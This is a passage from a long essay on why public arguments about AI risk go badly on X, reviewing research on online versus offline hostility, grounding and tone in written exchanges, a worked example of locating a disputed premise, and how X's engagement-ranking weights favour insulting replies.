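A less obvious problem is that the questions measure total hostile acts, not hostile acts per conversation. In Studies 1 and 2, people talked about politics less online than offline (0.18 against 0.25 in the United States, 0.19 against 0.26 in Denmark) but reported about as many hostile acts, so each online conversation was more hostile on average. Someone deciding whether to argue on X or in person needs to know the rate per conversation, but the scales are too coarse to show how much higher it was online. This objection doesn't apply to Study 4, where people discussed politics about equally often in both settings.

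"Online" in these surveys covers everything from a family Facebook group to 4chan, and most participants were not regular users of Twitter. One platform could make people much more hostile while another makes them slightly less hostile, and the average would hide both effects. Features of online discussion could also offset each other. Bor and Petersen suggest, for example, that its speed might raise hostility while its public nature lowers it. Study 4 also counted video calls as offline, so it compared written exchanges with conversations in which people could see and hear each other.

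Finally, the surveys measured only hostility. People could be exactly as rude online as in person and still understand each other far worse there.

### Replications since 2021

A much larger study also found that people who are more hostile online tend to be more hostile offline. Bor, Marie and colleagues (2026), in *Social media users experience more political hostility…*, surveyed 15,202 people in 30 countries during 2023. Before collecting the data, they predicted that the standardized link between online and offline hostility would be stronger than 0.5. It was 0.77 overall and above 0.5 in every country. Status-seeking again predicted online hostility everywhere. To the researchers' surprise, affective polarization did not.

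This confirms that the same people tend to be hostile in both settings. It is weaker evidence that they are equally hostile in both, because a link of 0.77 could exist even if everyone were somewhat ruder online. Bor and colleagues also concede that some people may pick up hostile habits online and carry them into the rest of their lives. Such people would report being equally rude in both places, even though the internet had caused their rudeness.

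In *The offline roots of online hostility*, Rasmussen, Bor and Petersen (2024) measured how hostile 4,931 Danish Twitter users were in their tweets and matched them to government records instead of relying on self-reports. The more hostile users had many more criminal verdicts, which is hard to explain as an effect of typing to strangers. Hostile users also tended to have had better school grades and parents of higher social standing, because people from such backgrounds take more interest in politics. Education evidently doesn't keep people civil, so arguments about AI risk can turn hostile even among researchers and executives.

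Petersen and Bor (2022), in *Hostility in political debates online and offline*, found that the people who report being targets are also largely the same online and in person. Most of the aggressors and most of their targets are young men.

Petersen wrote or co-wrote all of these studies. They use different methods and cover different countries, so they don't just repeat one result, but it would help to have a study by a team that expected the opposite.

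### Ordinary people who turn nasty

The best-known evidence on the other side is an experiment in *Anyone Can Become a Troll* (2017). Cheng, Bernstein and colleagues gave 667 Americans either an easy quiz or one so hard that most who took it failed, which put the second group in a bad mood. Everyone then read an article about the 2016 Democratic primary and had to post at least one comment. The first three comments under the article were ordinary for some participants and abusive for others.

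Two experts then judged each new comment without knowing which group its writer was in. They counted 35% of posts as trolling among people who had taken the easy quiz and read ordinary comments. A bad mood or a nasty thread alone raised this to just under half, and both together raised it to 68%. These rates are high partly because the experts counted irrelevant remarks and mild sarcasm as trolling, but the increase is large, and random assignment means differences in personality can't explain it.

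Cheng and colleagues then studied more than 16 million comments from 2012 and 2013 on CNN's website, where readers could flag comments as abusive. When none of the first four comments in an exchange was flagged, a fifth comment by someone new to the exchange was flagged 2% of the time. That rose to 7% when one of the four was flagged and 49% when all four were. Some of this pattern could come from subjects that make everyone angry, though a weaker version appeared when the team compared exchanges under the same article. The team also tried to predict who would write a flagged comment. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, predictions based on the preceding comments scored 0.74, and those based on the writer's whole record scored 0.66.

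Bor and Petersen reply that Cheng and colleagues had removed banned users, many of them obvious trolls, from most of the analysis. Removing the people with the worst personalities makes personality look unimportant among those who remain. Cheng and colleagues also point out that 26% of flagged comments came from people with no earlier flags, but the other 74% came from people with at least one. They also never compared online behavior with offline behavior, and someone who has just failed a test may snap at people in person too.

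I think that reply is right as far as it goes, but it leaves a puzzle.

Study 8 found that people see more attacks online, and Cheng and colleagues found that seeing attacks makes people more likely to attack. Together these findings predict that ordinary people will be more hostile online, but the surveys don't show this. One possible explanation is that Cheng's participants had to comment, whereas a peaceful person who sees a hostile thread on X can scroll past it. Hostile threads would then make the people who choose to reply more hostile, but not the average user.

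Evidence from Twitter also suggests that hostility depends partly on circumstances. *User Engagement and the Toxicity of Tweets* (2022) covers more than 85,300 conversations. When the first reply to a toxic tweet was also toxic, the rest of the conversation tended to be worse. Rasmussen and Petersen (2023), in *The event-driven nature of online political hostility*, found that outside events drove every major shift in hostility on Twitter during the 2020 American election year, and that divisive events drew in users who weren't normally hostile. Coxon's resignation in September 2026 may also have drawn usually calm people into the backlash.

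### How a few people can fill a feed

A little arithmetic shows how much connectivity could explain. Suppose that a share p of people are hostile, that each of them posts a times as often as anyone else, and that each of their posts reaches r times as many readers. The share of everything people read that comes from hostile writers is then

par / (par + 1 − p)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5% of people are hostile, that they post 10 times as often as everyone else, and that each of their posts reaches 3 times as many readers. Hostile people then write (0.05 × 10 × 3) / (0.05 × 10 × 3 + 0.95), or about 61%, of what everyone reads. If the same population were seated at random at dinner tables of eight, about two thirds of the tables would have no hostile person, and at the others the hostile guest couldn't easily talk ten times as much as everyone else. Most of the dinners would be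 pleasant while the feed seemed full of hostile people, even though nobody had become more hostile online.

Hostile people also write posts that aren't hostile. If 30% of their posts are hostile, the hostile share of what people read is about 18%, rather than the 61% it would be if all of their posts were.

Real values of a and r seem to be lower. *Political engagement and online political hostality among American X/Twitter users* (Rasmussen, Osmundsen and Petersen, 2026) combined surveys with over nine million posts from 2019 to 2021. Users well above the average in hostility wrote about 900 posts and had about 370 followers, compared with 420 posts and 220 followers for the average user. That makes a about 2.1 and r about 1.7. At these values, if 5% of people are hostile, they write about 16% of what people read, three times their share of the population but far from a majority. Follower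 counts leave out any extra reach from X's ranking software, so the true figure could be higher.

On Reddit, accounts that post severely toxic comments also post far more overall than other accounts. In *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content*, Lee, Neumann and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed data in which 3.1% of active accounts had posted at least one severely toxic comment over 18 months. Those accounts wrote 33.3% of all content on the site, toxic or not, which is roughly 16 times as much per account as the others. Part of this gap comes from the definition, since someone who writes 10,000 comments has far more chances to post a severely toxic one than someone who writes ten.

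Americans guessed that about 41% of Reddit accounts had posted such comments. They could tell what counted as toxic, since they sorted sample comments accurately, and they were nearly right about how much of the site's content came from toxic accounts. But they greatly overestimated the number of those accounts. After Lee and colleagues told them the true figure, participants felt better and saw somewhat less moral decline in their fellow citizens.

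The 3.1% depends heavily on the threshold, however. It counts accounts with comments that nine in ten readers would call severely toxic. If the threshold is half of readers, the share rises to 33.1%. *The Structure of Toxic Conversations on Twitter* (2021) also reports that most toxicity came from many low to moderately toxic users, and that the most active users had a smaller share of toxic tweets than the least active. So a small minority writes the worst abuse, but many people are sometimes unpleasant. Educated people arguing about AI probably sneer more than they threaten, and blocking a few accounts won't get rid of the sneering.

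### The same opponents on X and in a room

The people in these surveys mostly talk politics in person with friends, family and others who agree with them. But people who say that AI-risk arguments go better in person usually mean meetings between opponents who agreed to attend. Bor and Petersen's results don't directly cover such meetings. People could be as rude online as they are in everyday political talk and still be much more polite at a workshop.

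The average participant in Study 8 saw many more attacks on strangers online than in person, but few more on themselves. Well-known people can also receive many more attacks on themselves online, because their audiences there are much larger. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 5% of any audience is hostile. A researcher who gives a talk to 40 people faces two hostile listeners. If 200,000 people read the same researcher's post, 10,000 of them are hostile, and if only one in a hundred of those replies, the researcher gets 100 insults. The researcher will truthfully report far more hostility on X than in person, even if nobody behaves differently in the two places.

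The connectivity hypothesis has more trouble explaining a critic who calls an opponent a cultist on X and asks the same opponent careful questions over dinner a week later. If this happens often, hostility can't just be a fixed trait that X makes visible, though it doesn't have to mean that screens destroy empathy. Study 7 showed that ambitious people can adjust their tone at will. Someone who uses hostility to gain status has reason to use it in front of followers who enjoy it, and to drop it at a dinner where everyone would think less of them for it. For most people, the rewards for rudeness may be much the same online and offline, which would explain why the surveys found so little difference. Those rewards could be very different for a prominent accelerationist or safety advocate.

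If connectivity explains most of the gap, each camp in the AI-risk dispute looks worse in the other's feed than it really is. Civil workshops are also weaker evidence that meeting in person makes people more civil, since the same guests might have been civil online.

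## How short public posts lose the content of an argument

An argument on X can fail even when nobody is rude, as in Ana and Ben's invented exchange about railways. Ana could have found out what Ben meant by asking one question. Face to face, she would probably have asked it, or just looked puzzled, and Ben would have explained himself. Asking on X takes more effort than most people want to spend, and an argument about AI risk may need dozens of such questions.

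### Checking and repair in conversation

Grounding is how two speakers check that each has understood the other before going on. In *Grounding in Communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) analyze a recorded conversation in which Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. Alan speaks the whole question, but Barbara isn't sure of the end of it, so he hasn't yet managed to ask her anything. They fix this in four words when Barbara says "have a car?" and Alan says "yeah", and Barbara then answers no.

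On this account, a contribution to a conversation is complete only when the listener has given evidence of understanding it. Speakers watch for signs of trouble, but they also look for signs that the listener is following, such as a nod, an "uh huh", a relevant reply or continued eye contact. If the listener frowns, the speaker tries again, often mid-sentence.

How much people check that they have understood each other depends on what they need from the conversation. In British calls to directory enquiries, customers repeated the number back in more than 70% of their responses to it, because one wrong digit would make it useless. Speakers also break difficult material into instalments and wait for a response to each. Friends who are gossiping can leave a lot unchecked. An argument about AI risk needs checking more like a phone number does, since "we will lose control of AI" could mean that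 nobody can switch a system off, or that companies will deploy it faster than governments can write rules. A listener who picks the wrong meaning will also misunderstand every later point that depends on it.

### The same steps in a thread

Clark and Brennan wrote before social media existed, but they compared seven media, including telephone calls, letters and e-mail. They predicted that people try to keep the joint effort of understanding low, so they will use whichever checks are easy in their medium. The right-hand column below applies their list of communication burdens to X.

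| What people need to do | Face to face | In an X thread |
|---|---|---|
| Show that they follow | Nod or say "yeah" while the other person talks | Write another post, or leave a like, which may signal approval rather than understanding |
| Ask what a word meant | A few words, answered at once | A public reply, which the writer may see hours later or never |
| Interpret a silence | Even a short gap suggests a problem | The other person may agree, be annoyed or be asleep |
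| Keep track of what a remark answers | Turns come in order | Other people's posts come in between |
| Correct a slip | Fix it in mid-sentence | Post a correction that many readers of the original won't see |

Letter writers make up for slow replies by putting more into each letter. They define their terms and answer the objections they expect. Short posts leave no room for that, so a thread has slow replies, like a correspondence, and short messages, like a chat. A higher length limit would not make the replies faster.

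When checking is expensive, people guess instead, as Ana and Ben both did.

### Guessing at tone

Writers are bad at noticing when readers will have to guess what they mean. In one of five experiments in *Egocentrism over e-mail* (Kruger, Epley and colleagues, 2005), students sent partners sarcastic and serious statements by either e-mail or voice. The senders expected their partners to identify the tone about 78% of the time in both cases. Partners identified it 73% of the time by voice but only 56% by e-mail, where random guessing would have given 50%.

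Kruger and colleagues attribute the problem to the difficulty of setting aside one's own perspective. Someone who rereads their own sarcastic sentence still hears the sarcasm, so they don't notice that others might miss it. Monica Riordan and Lauren Trichtinger later ran three studies with e-mails from both friends and strangers, and people again judged the emotional tone badly. Readers made errors in both directions, often taking friendly jokes as hostile but also taking some caustic remarks as praise, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *You're Joking*.

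A reply like "good luck switching it off" to a post about AI risk could be a joke between allies, a serious warning or a sneer. Regular users of X have clues that the students lacked, such as the writer's earlier posts and the writer's camp. Those clues might help them guess what the writer meant, or might lead them to read every ambiguous remark from the other camp as an insult.

### Hearing an opponent and reading one

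Readers can mistake a joke for a sneer, and they may also underrate the thinking behind a view they dislike. Schroeder, Kardas and Epley (2017), in *The Humanizing Voice*, recorded people explaining their opinions and had others watch the video, listen to the sound alone, or read a transcript. These raters then scored the speaker on traits such as being rational, sophisticated and adult, from −3 (much less than the average person) to 3 (much more).

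The first experiment used six speakers with strong views on abortion, the war in Afghanistan or music. Raters who disagreed with the speaker gave an average of 0.63 when they listened and 0.06 when they read the same words. The gap appeared again with voters in the 2016 American primaries (0.63 against 0.09), with Clinton and Trump supporters on the weekend before that year's election (0.45 against 0.07), and when a new group heard or read the primary voters' recordings (0.66 against 0.28). Because transcripts can make anyone look clumsy, speakers in two of the experiments also wrote out their case themselves. Opponents rated these written statements about as low as the transcripts.

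In these experiments, seeing the speaker's face made no significant difference once people could hear the voice. A personal essay, *Arguing on the Internet*, ranks ways of arguing from best to worst as in person, video call, phone call and text. The experiments support ranking phone calls above text, but not video calls above phone calls.

Schroeder and colleagues describe the low ratings as dehumanization, which seems too strong, because a score near zero means that readers thought their opponents were about as rational as the average person. In two experiments, voice also improved ratings of allies, though the team had expected it to matter only between people who disagree. When a computer voice read the transcripts aloud, its rationality scores fell between those for the human voice and the text and did not differ significantly from either. Its warmth scores were lower than both. So it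 is unclear what in a human voice produces the effect.

None of these raters could reply. Bevis, Schroeder and Yeomans tested real conversations in *Speaking Makes Disagreement More Constructive Than Writing*. They paired students who disagreed strongly about a subject such as drug legalization or reparations for slavery, and randomly assigned each pair to talk or type. In the first study, with 146 pairs, people who talked without video rated mutual understanding at 4.95 on a scale from 0 to 6, while people who typed rated it at 4.30. Those who talked also reported less conflict, 1.51 against 1.93. Three more laboratory studies, with 597 pairs in total, all found the same advantage in understanding, but only one found a significant difference in conflict.

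These pairs had no audience or feed and little reason to show off, and text still did worse than talking. But the experiments also cast doubt on the grounding explanation. If talking works better because people can check and repair understanding as they go, its advantage should shrink when they can't. Bevis and colleagues had some pairs deliver one prepared statement each instead of going back and forth, and made others take turns with pauses between messages. Neither change made a significant difference to the advantage of talking, nor did doubling the length of the conversation. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a fairly large effect, so these results don't refute Clark and Brennan. They do suggest that part of the benefit comes from the voice itself, and that faster replies alone might not fix an argument on X.

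Only one part of the project measured whether people were understood, as opposed to whether they felt understood. At an evening event at Arizona State University, students discussed the wall on the Mexican border, either talking for six minutes or typing for twelve, and then guessed their partners' positions. Those who talked guessed more accurately, by about 0.6 of a point on a seven-point scale, despite having half the time. But a student could guess exactly how strongly a partner opposed the wall without knowing why, and most of the disagreement about AI risk is about reasons.

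### What podcast guests disagree about

One team of researchers mapped the reasons behind people's views on AI using the Lex Fridman Podcast, on which researchers and technology executives talk for two or three hours at a time. The team took nearly every episode from April 2018 to March 2026 and used language models to summarize each guest's views on AI. Two models then independently broke each argument into its premises, including any the guest had left unspoken, and a third model resolved the differences between their versions. This produced 1,943 conclusions about the effects of AI, each with the chain of premises leading to it.

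For existential risk, the team paired every optimistic argument with every pessimistic one by a different person, which gave 9,182 pairs. The conclusions actually conflicted in 7,526 of them. The team used the models to find the premises on which each pair disagreed, and to judge whether each disagreement would disappear if the two people settled another one. Disagreements that would remain counted as roots. The table compares how common each type of premise was with its share of the root disagreements.

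| Type of premise | Example | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Good AI systems will keep bad ones in check | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | Superintelligence will arrive gradually | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Factual | Past technologies have had accidents that people learned from | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Evaluative | Losing control of our future would be terrible | 16.6% | 11.1% |

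The guests disagree mainly about what causes what, and then about what will happen. Facts make up the largest share of what they say but less than a fifth of what they disagree about, and values make up even less of the disagreement. Disputes about AI and jobs look similar, except that forecasts are the main source of disagreement. AI companionship was the only topic where values and definitions seemed to play a larger part in the disagreement than their share of the premises would suggest, and that sample was too small to be sure.

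One example is the team's comparison of Yann LeCun with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control a superintelligence. Both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, whether many well-behaved systems could make a disaster recoverable, and whether the history of fixing dangerous technology applies to a mistake that nobody survives. They also disagree on four other points, but these all follow from the question of how fast AI will improve, so two people would waste their time arguing about any of them before dealing with that question.

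Some caution is needed because models did nearly all of the analysis. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation, but they worked from model-written summaries and didn't check the comparisons between guests. People also tend to leave value premises unspoken, and the models had to supply 42.5% of them. The guests are mostly experts talking to a friendly host, and politicians and activists on X may well differ more over values.

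If the finding is roughly right, the premises that matter most here are causal claims, which short posts convey worst. A post can state a disputed fact and link to the evidence, but a causal claim usually needs several steps, each open to doubt. A claim like "good AIs will stop bad AIs" sounds naive to anyone who hasn't heard those steps. The team catalogued 70 distinct causal stories about existential risk, counting both sides, so a reader who learns only that someone is an optimist knows very little about that person's argument.

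### Finding one premise among six

Some disagreements have only one premise. If one person is 80% sure that a quotation is genuine and another is 10% sure, they have already said where they differ. An argument for AI risk needs several things to be true together. Suppose Ana breaks hers into six premises, each of which assumes that the ones before it hold:

1. Within thirty years, some company builds an AI system that outperforms people at nearly all intellectual work.
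2. People let such systems carry out long plans with little supervision.
3. At least one of these systems has aims its makers didn't intend.
4. No small, early failure warns people in time to fix the problem.
5. The system is able to take control away from people.
6. Most people die as a result.

Ana gives each premise a probability of 0.8. Ben agrees with her on five of them, but he expects early warnings and gives the fourth premise only 0.1. To get the probability of the whole chain, each of them multiplies the six numbers:

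Ana: 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.26

Ben: 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.03

If they share only their conclusions, Ana says 26% and Ben says 3%. She will probably think he takes none of this seriously, and he may think she has been reading too much science fiction, although they agree on five of the six premises. The two numbers don't show that they disagree about the fourth. Ben would also have arrived at 3% if he had doubted any one of the other five instead, or if he were mildly sceptical of all six and gave each a probability of about 0.57.

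Suppose instead that Ana asks him about each premise in turn. She will find the crux after at most six questions, and after three or four on average if it is equally likely to be any of the premises. They could find it faster by asking about several premises at once. For example, both would say there is about a 51% chance that the first three all hold, so they must disagree about one of the last three. Three such questions are always enough to find a single difference, though few people can multiply conditional probabilities in their heads.

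Arguing about the wrong premise barely changes the conclusion. If Ana convinces Ben that the fifth premise has a probability of 0.9 rather than 0.8, his probability for the conclusion rises from 3.3% to 3.7%. If she instead convinces him that early warnings are as unlikely as she thinks, it rises to 26%. If he convinces her that they are likely, hers falls to 3%.

When people post only their conclusions, they can also hide a disagreement. Someone who thinks superhuman AI is a fantasy and someone who thinks it is coming soon but will be easy to control might both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 3%. They will like each other's posts and may never find out that they disagree about whether superhuman AI is coming soon.

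A real dispute may have more than one crux. The pairs of podcast arguments had 1.7 root disagreements on average, so two people who find one should keep looking. Ben might also reject Ana's list, because if AI could cause a catastrophe by several routes, multiplying the probabilities along one of them underestimates the total risk. But Ana would learn more about the structure of his view from that objection than from "3%".

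### Six critics at once

Even the slow version of this search is easy face to face. Suppose each of the six questems needs one clarification, so that Ben asks what Ana means by "little supervision" and she tells him before he answers. Each premise then takes four remarks, and all six take 24, or about four minutes at ten seconds per remark. If Ana and Ben instead wait an average of twenty minutes for each other's posts, the same exchange takes eight hours, and both have to stay interested all day.

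A public thread also doesn't let two people talk without others joining in. Imagine that Ana posts her 26% estimate and six critics reply. Each agrees with her on five premises and gives 0.1 to the remaining one, but each doubts a different premise. All six therefore put the risk at 3% and think she is badly wrong, even though five of them agree with her about any given premise. Neither Ana nor anyone reading along will notice this agreement, because people reply about the step they reject and rarely list the steps they accept. The critics will seem to have refuted every part of her argument.

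Ana can't conduct a search under these conditions. If she explains to the first critic why she expects superhuman AI within thirty years, the other five, who already agree with that, may suspect her of dodging their objections. If she questions one critic properly, replies arrive in between from the others and from newcomers who haven't read her earlier answers. Because X ranks replies, a newcomer may see her answer to one critic and mistake it for a weak answer to another. With so little room in each reply, it is easiest for her to restate her conclusion more firmly.

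The critics may also mean different things by her words. One may take "outperforms people" to require consciousness, while another thinks that current systems already qualify. *Arguing on the Internet* complains that Twitter arguments are often about the definitions of words or misrepresented claims. Definitions were much less of a problem among the podcast guests, accounting for at most 4% of their root disagreements on existential risk. One likely reason is that Fridman asks his guests what they mean. If so, many quarrels over definitions on X happen because people don't ask each other this, and there may be no deeper disagreement about definitions.

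### What writing does better

People should also discuss AI risk in writing, which has several advantages that Clark and Brennan list. Readers, including third parties, can go back over a written message, and the writer can revise it in private before sending it. Delay does a writer little harm, whereas a speaker who stops for half a minute to think will seem lost or evasive. Listening is generally easier than reading, but Clark and Brennan allow that reading may be easier for complicated instructions and abstract arguments, and the case for AI risk is abstract.

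Few people could follow the six conditional premises in Ana's list by ear and remember the number attached to each, but most could on paper. A writer can also link to the forecast or experiment behind a number so that readers can check it. Someone making the same claim over dinner has to rely on memory and confidence, and the more fluent speaker may win on fluency alone. A written record also makes it harder to misquote an opponent or to deny having said something last year.

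Most people seem to want these advantages. When Bevis and colleagues asked people how they would rather communicate with someone they expected to disagree with, 84% preferred writing. The team thinks this preference is a mistake, and the evidence supports that for short conversations with strangers. People who talked ended up somewhat closer to their partners' positions than people who typed, though that doesn't show they had heard better reasons. They may have moved because they liked the other person more, which is how Ana won over Ben.

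The experiments also tested only short, hurried writing. The students had at most twelve minutes, which was enough to type a few paragraphs but not to look up a source or sleep on a reply. Serious written argument about AI risk tends to run to thousands of words, with days between replies. The writer has room to set out all six premises, define the terms and say which premise matters most. On X, the same writer has only a few lines, and the first person to reply may have read no further than the first premise.

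## How audiences and ranking reward escalation

Suppose Ana posts that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 26%, and Ben disagrees. He could reply that he accepts five of her premises but expects early warnings, and explain why, or he could quote her post to his own followers and add, "Doomers have been wrong about every machine since the loom." The insult is quicker to write, and he has some reason to think it will get more attention. His followers will probably share it, X may show it to strangers, Ana's allies may take it as typical of his side and respond with insults of their own, and Ben will see that his insult got attention. Researchers have studied each of these steps, though almost always in political arguments rather than arguments about AI risk, and the evidence is much stronger for some steps than for others.

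### Writing for followers

Ben's insult gives Ana nothing to answer. He wrote it for his followers, who already think that people like Ana panic too easily.

An audience that knows the attacker's name may encourage online attacks more than anonymity does, though people often blame anonymity. *Digital Social Norm Enforcement* (Rost, Stahel and Frey, 2016) examined 532,197 comments on 1,612 online petitions over three years and found that commenters who gave their names were more aggressive than anonymous ones. That makes sense if people attack partly to earn credit, since nobody can credit an anonymous attacker. But commenters chose whether to give their names, so perhaps the angriest people just saw no reason to hide.

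The best-known evidence that audiences reward moral anger is *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, by William Brady and colleagues (2017). They collected 563,312 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change, and counted words that are both moral and emotional, such as "hate". Each additional word of this kind was associated with about 20% more retweets, a figure that later papers such as *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events* still build on. At that rate, a tweet with three such words would get about 17 retweets for every ten that a tweet with none gets. The extra sharing happened mostly among people with the same politics, as *Prestige, Pride, and Belief* notes. Moral language would therefore help Ben reach his followers' friends more than Ana's.

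This result has not held up well. Burton, Cruz and Hahn tested it on several other collections of tweets in *Reconsidering evidence of moral contagion in online social networks* (2021). A model that counted moral-emotional words did no better than an absurd one that counted the letters X, Y and Z. Brady and Jay Van Bavel, a co-author of the original study, later pooled 27 studies and still found an effect, but a smaller one, with about 13% more sharing per word. Even if that average is right, it is a poor guide to how any particular tweet will do. Subjects that make people angry may also lead to more moral words and more retweets, without the words causing the retweets.

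Mentioning the other side seems to increase sharing more than moral wording does. In *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (2021), Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden analyzed about 2.7 million Facebook and Twitter posts by American news outlets and members of Congress. Each word referring to the opposing political side raised the odds of sharing by 67%. On average, this effect was nearly seven times as strong as that of moral-emotional language. The team counted all references to opponents, not only insulting ones, but on Facebook such posts drew many "angry" reactions.

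That pattern also depends on circumstances. *Ingroup solidarity drives social media engagement after political crises* examines posts by partisan accounts around two events in July 2024, the attempted assassination of Donald Trump and the end of Joe Biden's campaign. For both parties, hostility towards the other side was ordinarily the best predictor of engagement. Right after each event, expressions of solidarity with one's own side became a much better predictor than before. Researchers had seen similar shifts after terror attacks and military invasions. So a camp that feels threatened may reward loyalty at least as much as attacks.

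Nobody seems to have tested whether adding "doomer" or "accelerationist" to a post about AI risk gets it shared more. Both words name an out-group, so Rathje's result gives some reason to expect that it would. But that study looked at the accounts of politicians and news outlets, whose followers may enjoy partisan attacks more than an AI researcher's followers do.

### How the feed scores a post

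Ben's followers can share only what they see, and X's software decides much of that. Like most large platforms, X uses engagement ranking, which orders a feed by how likely each post is to draw likes, replies, reposts or clicks. Arvind Narayanan, one of the two "normal technology" authors, explains the method in *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* (2023). For each post and each reader, a model trained on past behavior estimates the probability of every reaction. The software multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

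score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a reply × chance of a reply) + …

Social media platforms score each post separately for each reader and place posts with higher scores higher in that reader's feed. The same post can therefore be near the top of one feed and missing from another.

Twitter published its ranking weights in the spring of 2023. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, reports that a reply at first counted for as much as 27 retweets. Twitter soon halved this figure. The *Engagement Weight Calculator*, a web page on the revised formula, gives 0.5 for a like and 13.5 for a reply. In *How the X (Twitter) Algorithm Works in 2026*, Partridge (2026) lists the penalties, which were 74 for negative feedback and 369 for a report.

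The table applies the revised weights to one of Ben's followers. The probabilities are invented, and the calculation leaves out clicks and video views.

| Reaction | Weight | Chance, careful answer | Points | Chance, insulting quote post | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 3% | 0.015 | 3% | 0.015 |
| Repost | 1 | 0.4% | 0.004 | 0.8% | 0.008 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 0.6% | 0.081 | 2% | 0.270 |
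| Reply that Ben then responds to | 75 | 0.1% | 0.075 | 0.2% | 0.150 |
| Negative feedback | −74 | 0.01% | −0.007 | 0.1% | −0.074 |
| Report | −369 | 0% | 0 | 0.01% | −0.037 |
| **Total** | | | **0.168** | | **0.332** |

This follower is equally likely to like either post, but the insult scores about twice as high, almost entirely because it attracts more replies. The insult still scores higher unless the chance of negative feedback rises from 0.1% to about 0.32%, and Ben's followers have little reason to give negative feedback on a joke at Ana's expense.

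The formula gave an angry reply the same weight as a thoughtful one. Suppose one of Ana's allies would never like Ben's post but has a 3% chance of writing a furious reply. That chance alone adds 0.03 × 13.5, or about 0.41 points, which is more than the post's total score for the friendly follower. Unless the ally is also likely to mute or report Ben, the formula would have strongly favored showing them the post, even though it would upset them.

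Doubling a post's score doesn't necessarily double its readers. Twitter multiplied paying subscribers' scores by two to four, but Narayanan points out that their reach could have grown by more or less than that, depending on how readers reacted and what the software learned from those reactions. Twitter also didn't release the trained models, so outsiders couldn't see what probabilities they assigned to real insults.

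### What X has disclosed since 2023

Musk promised to keep the 2023 release up to date, but X largely failed to, according to Social Media Today. X published new code in January 2026, which Musk called a victory for transparency. Researchers told Engadget that the code didn't help anyone trying to understand how X worked (*X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say*, 2026). The 13 August 2026 release was far more useful because it included the weights. Antipov's *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times more than a like", 2026) lists the main weights.

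| Predicted reaction | Weight in 2023 | Weight in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Quote post | None listed | 5 |
| Copying the link to share it | None listed | 20 |
| "Not interested" | −74, as negative feedback | −43.2 |
| Mute | −74, as negative feedback | −58.8 |
| Block | −74, as negative feedback | −31.2 |
| Report | −369 | −234 |

Some users divided 234 by 0.5 and claimed that one report cancels 468 likes. X's engineers added a note the next day explaining the mistake. The weights multiply the chance that a particular reader will react in a given way, and reports are on average more than a thousand times rarer than likes, so they need a large weight to have any effect. According to Antipov, X also says that a negative reaction mainly affects what it recommends to people who behave similarly, and counts only if the post appeared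 in the person's home feed. A group that opens Ana's post from a private chat and reports it together therefore shouldn't be able to bury it this way. But reports from Ana's allies also can't do much to stop Ben's insult from reaching his admirers.

Ben's insult has a smaller advantage under the 2026 weights. If we keep the same probabilities, treat all negative feedback as clicks on "not interested" and leave out the bonus for replies that Ben responds to, the careful answer scores 0.045 and the insult 0.056. Reading time could reverse this. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post based on the new code, reports that each second a reader is expected to spend on a post adds 0.004, so the careful answer would overtake the insult if it were expected to hold this reader about three seconds longer. The blog post warns that the model may rescale its predictions, which could change how much a second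 is worth relative to a like. Still, counting reading time gives long, careful posts a chance they didn't have in 2023, and the better predictions of reading time that Musk has announced could improve that chance, although people also spend a long time reading fights.

Other parts of the code discourage escalation in some ways and encourage it in others. A writer's second post in the same feed keeps only 62.5% of its score and the third about 44%, which makes it harder for one prolific and hostile account to fill a feed. But *A Like Is Worth 0.5* also finds that replies lose a quarter of their score, even when the reader follows the person who wrote them. Ben's careful answer would lose that quarter if he posted it where it belongs, under Ana's post. And because quote posts now have their own weight, X will tend to show Ana's post to people who are likely to quote it, including those who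 would quote it to mock her.

### Whether real feeds favor hostility

To find out whether ranking shows people more hostility than they would otherwise see, researchers have to examine actual feeds, not just the ranking weights. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, studied the feeds of about 800 Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first tweets Twitter's ranking chose for each person, along with the first tweets they would have seen in a feed ordered by time. Participants then answered questions about both sets.

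The ranked tweets were more partisan and more hostile to the other political side than those in the chronological feed, by 0.24 standard deviations in both cases. If hostility follows a bell curve, the average ranked tweet was more hostile than about 59% of the chronological ones, which is a real but modest difference. Participants also said the ranked political tweets made them feel worse about their political opponents.

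Participants rated the tweets chosen by the ranking algorithm slightly higher overall than chronological ones (by 0.06 standard deviations), but they rated the political tweets it chose lower (by 0.18). So Twitter can't easily defend the hostility by saying that it gave people what they wanted. An audit like this compares two feeds but doesn't show how either affects its readers. Showing that takes experiments that reorder people's feeds over several weeks.

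Replies seem to be a large part of the reason ranking rewards escalation. For *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues collected the feeds of 715 American X users in September and October 2024 and asked them about 19 personal values, such as tolerance and dominance. Posts from accounts they followed tended to match their values, but the posts X was more likely to promote into "For you" tended to conflict with them. In an interview for 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), Epstein traced the mismatch to replies. People mostly liked and reposted what they agreed with, but they often replied to posts that clashed with their values. Replies were only 6.8% of their interactions, yet X's algorithm appeared to learn more from them than from likes. Stanford HAI's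 *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes this as the algorithm mistaking outrage for interest.

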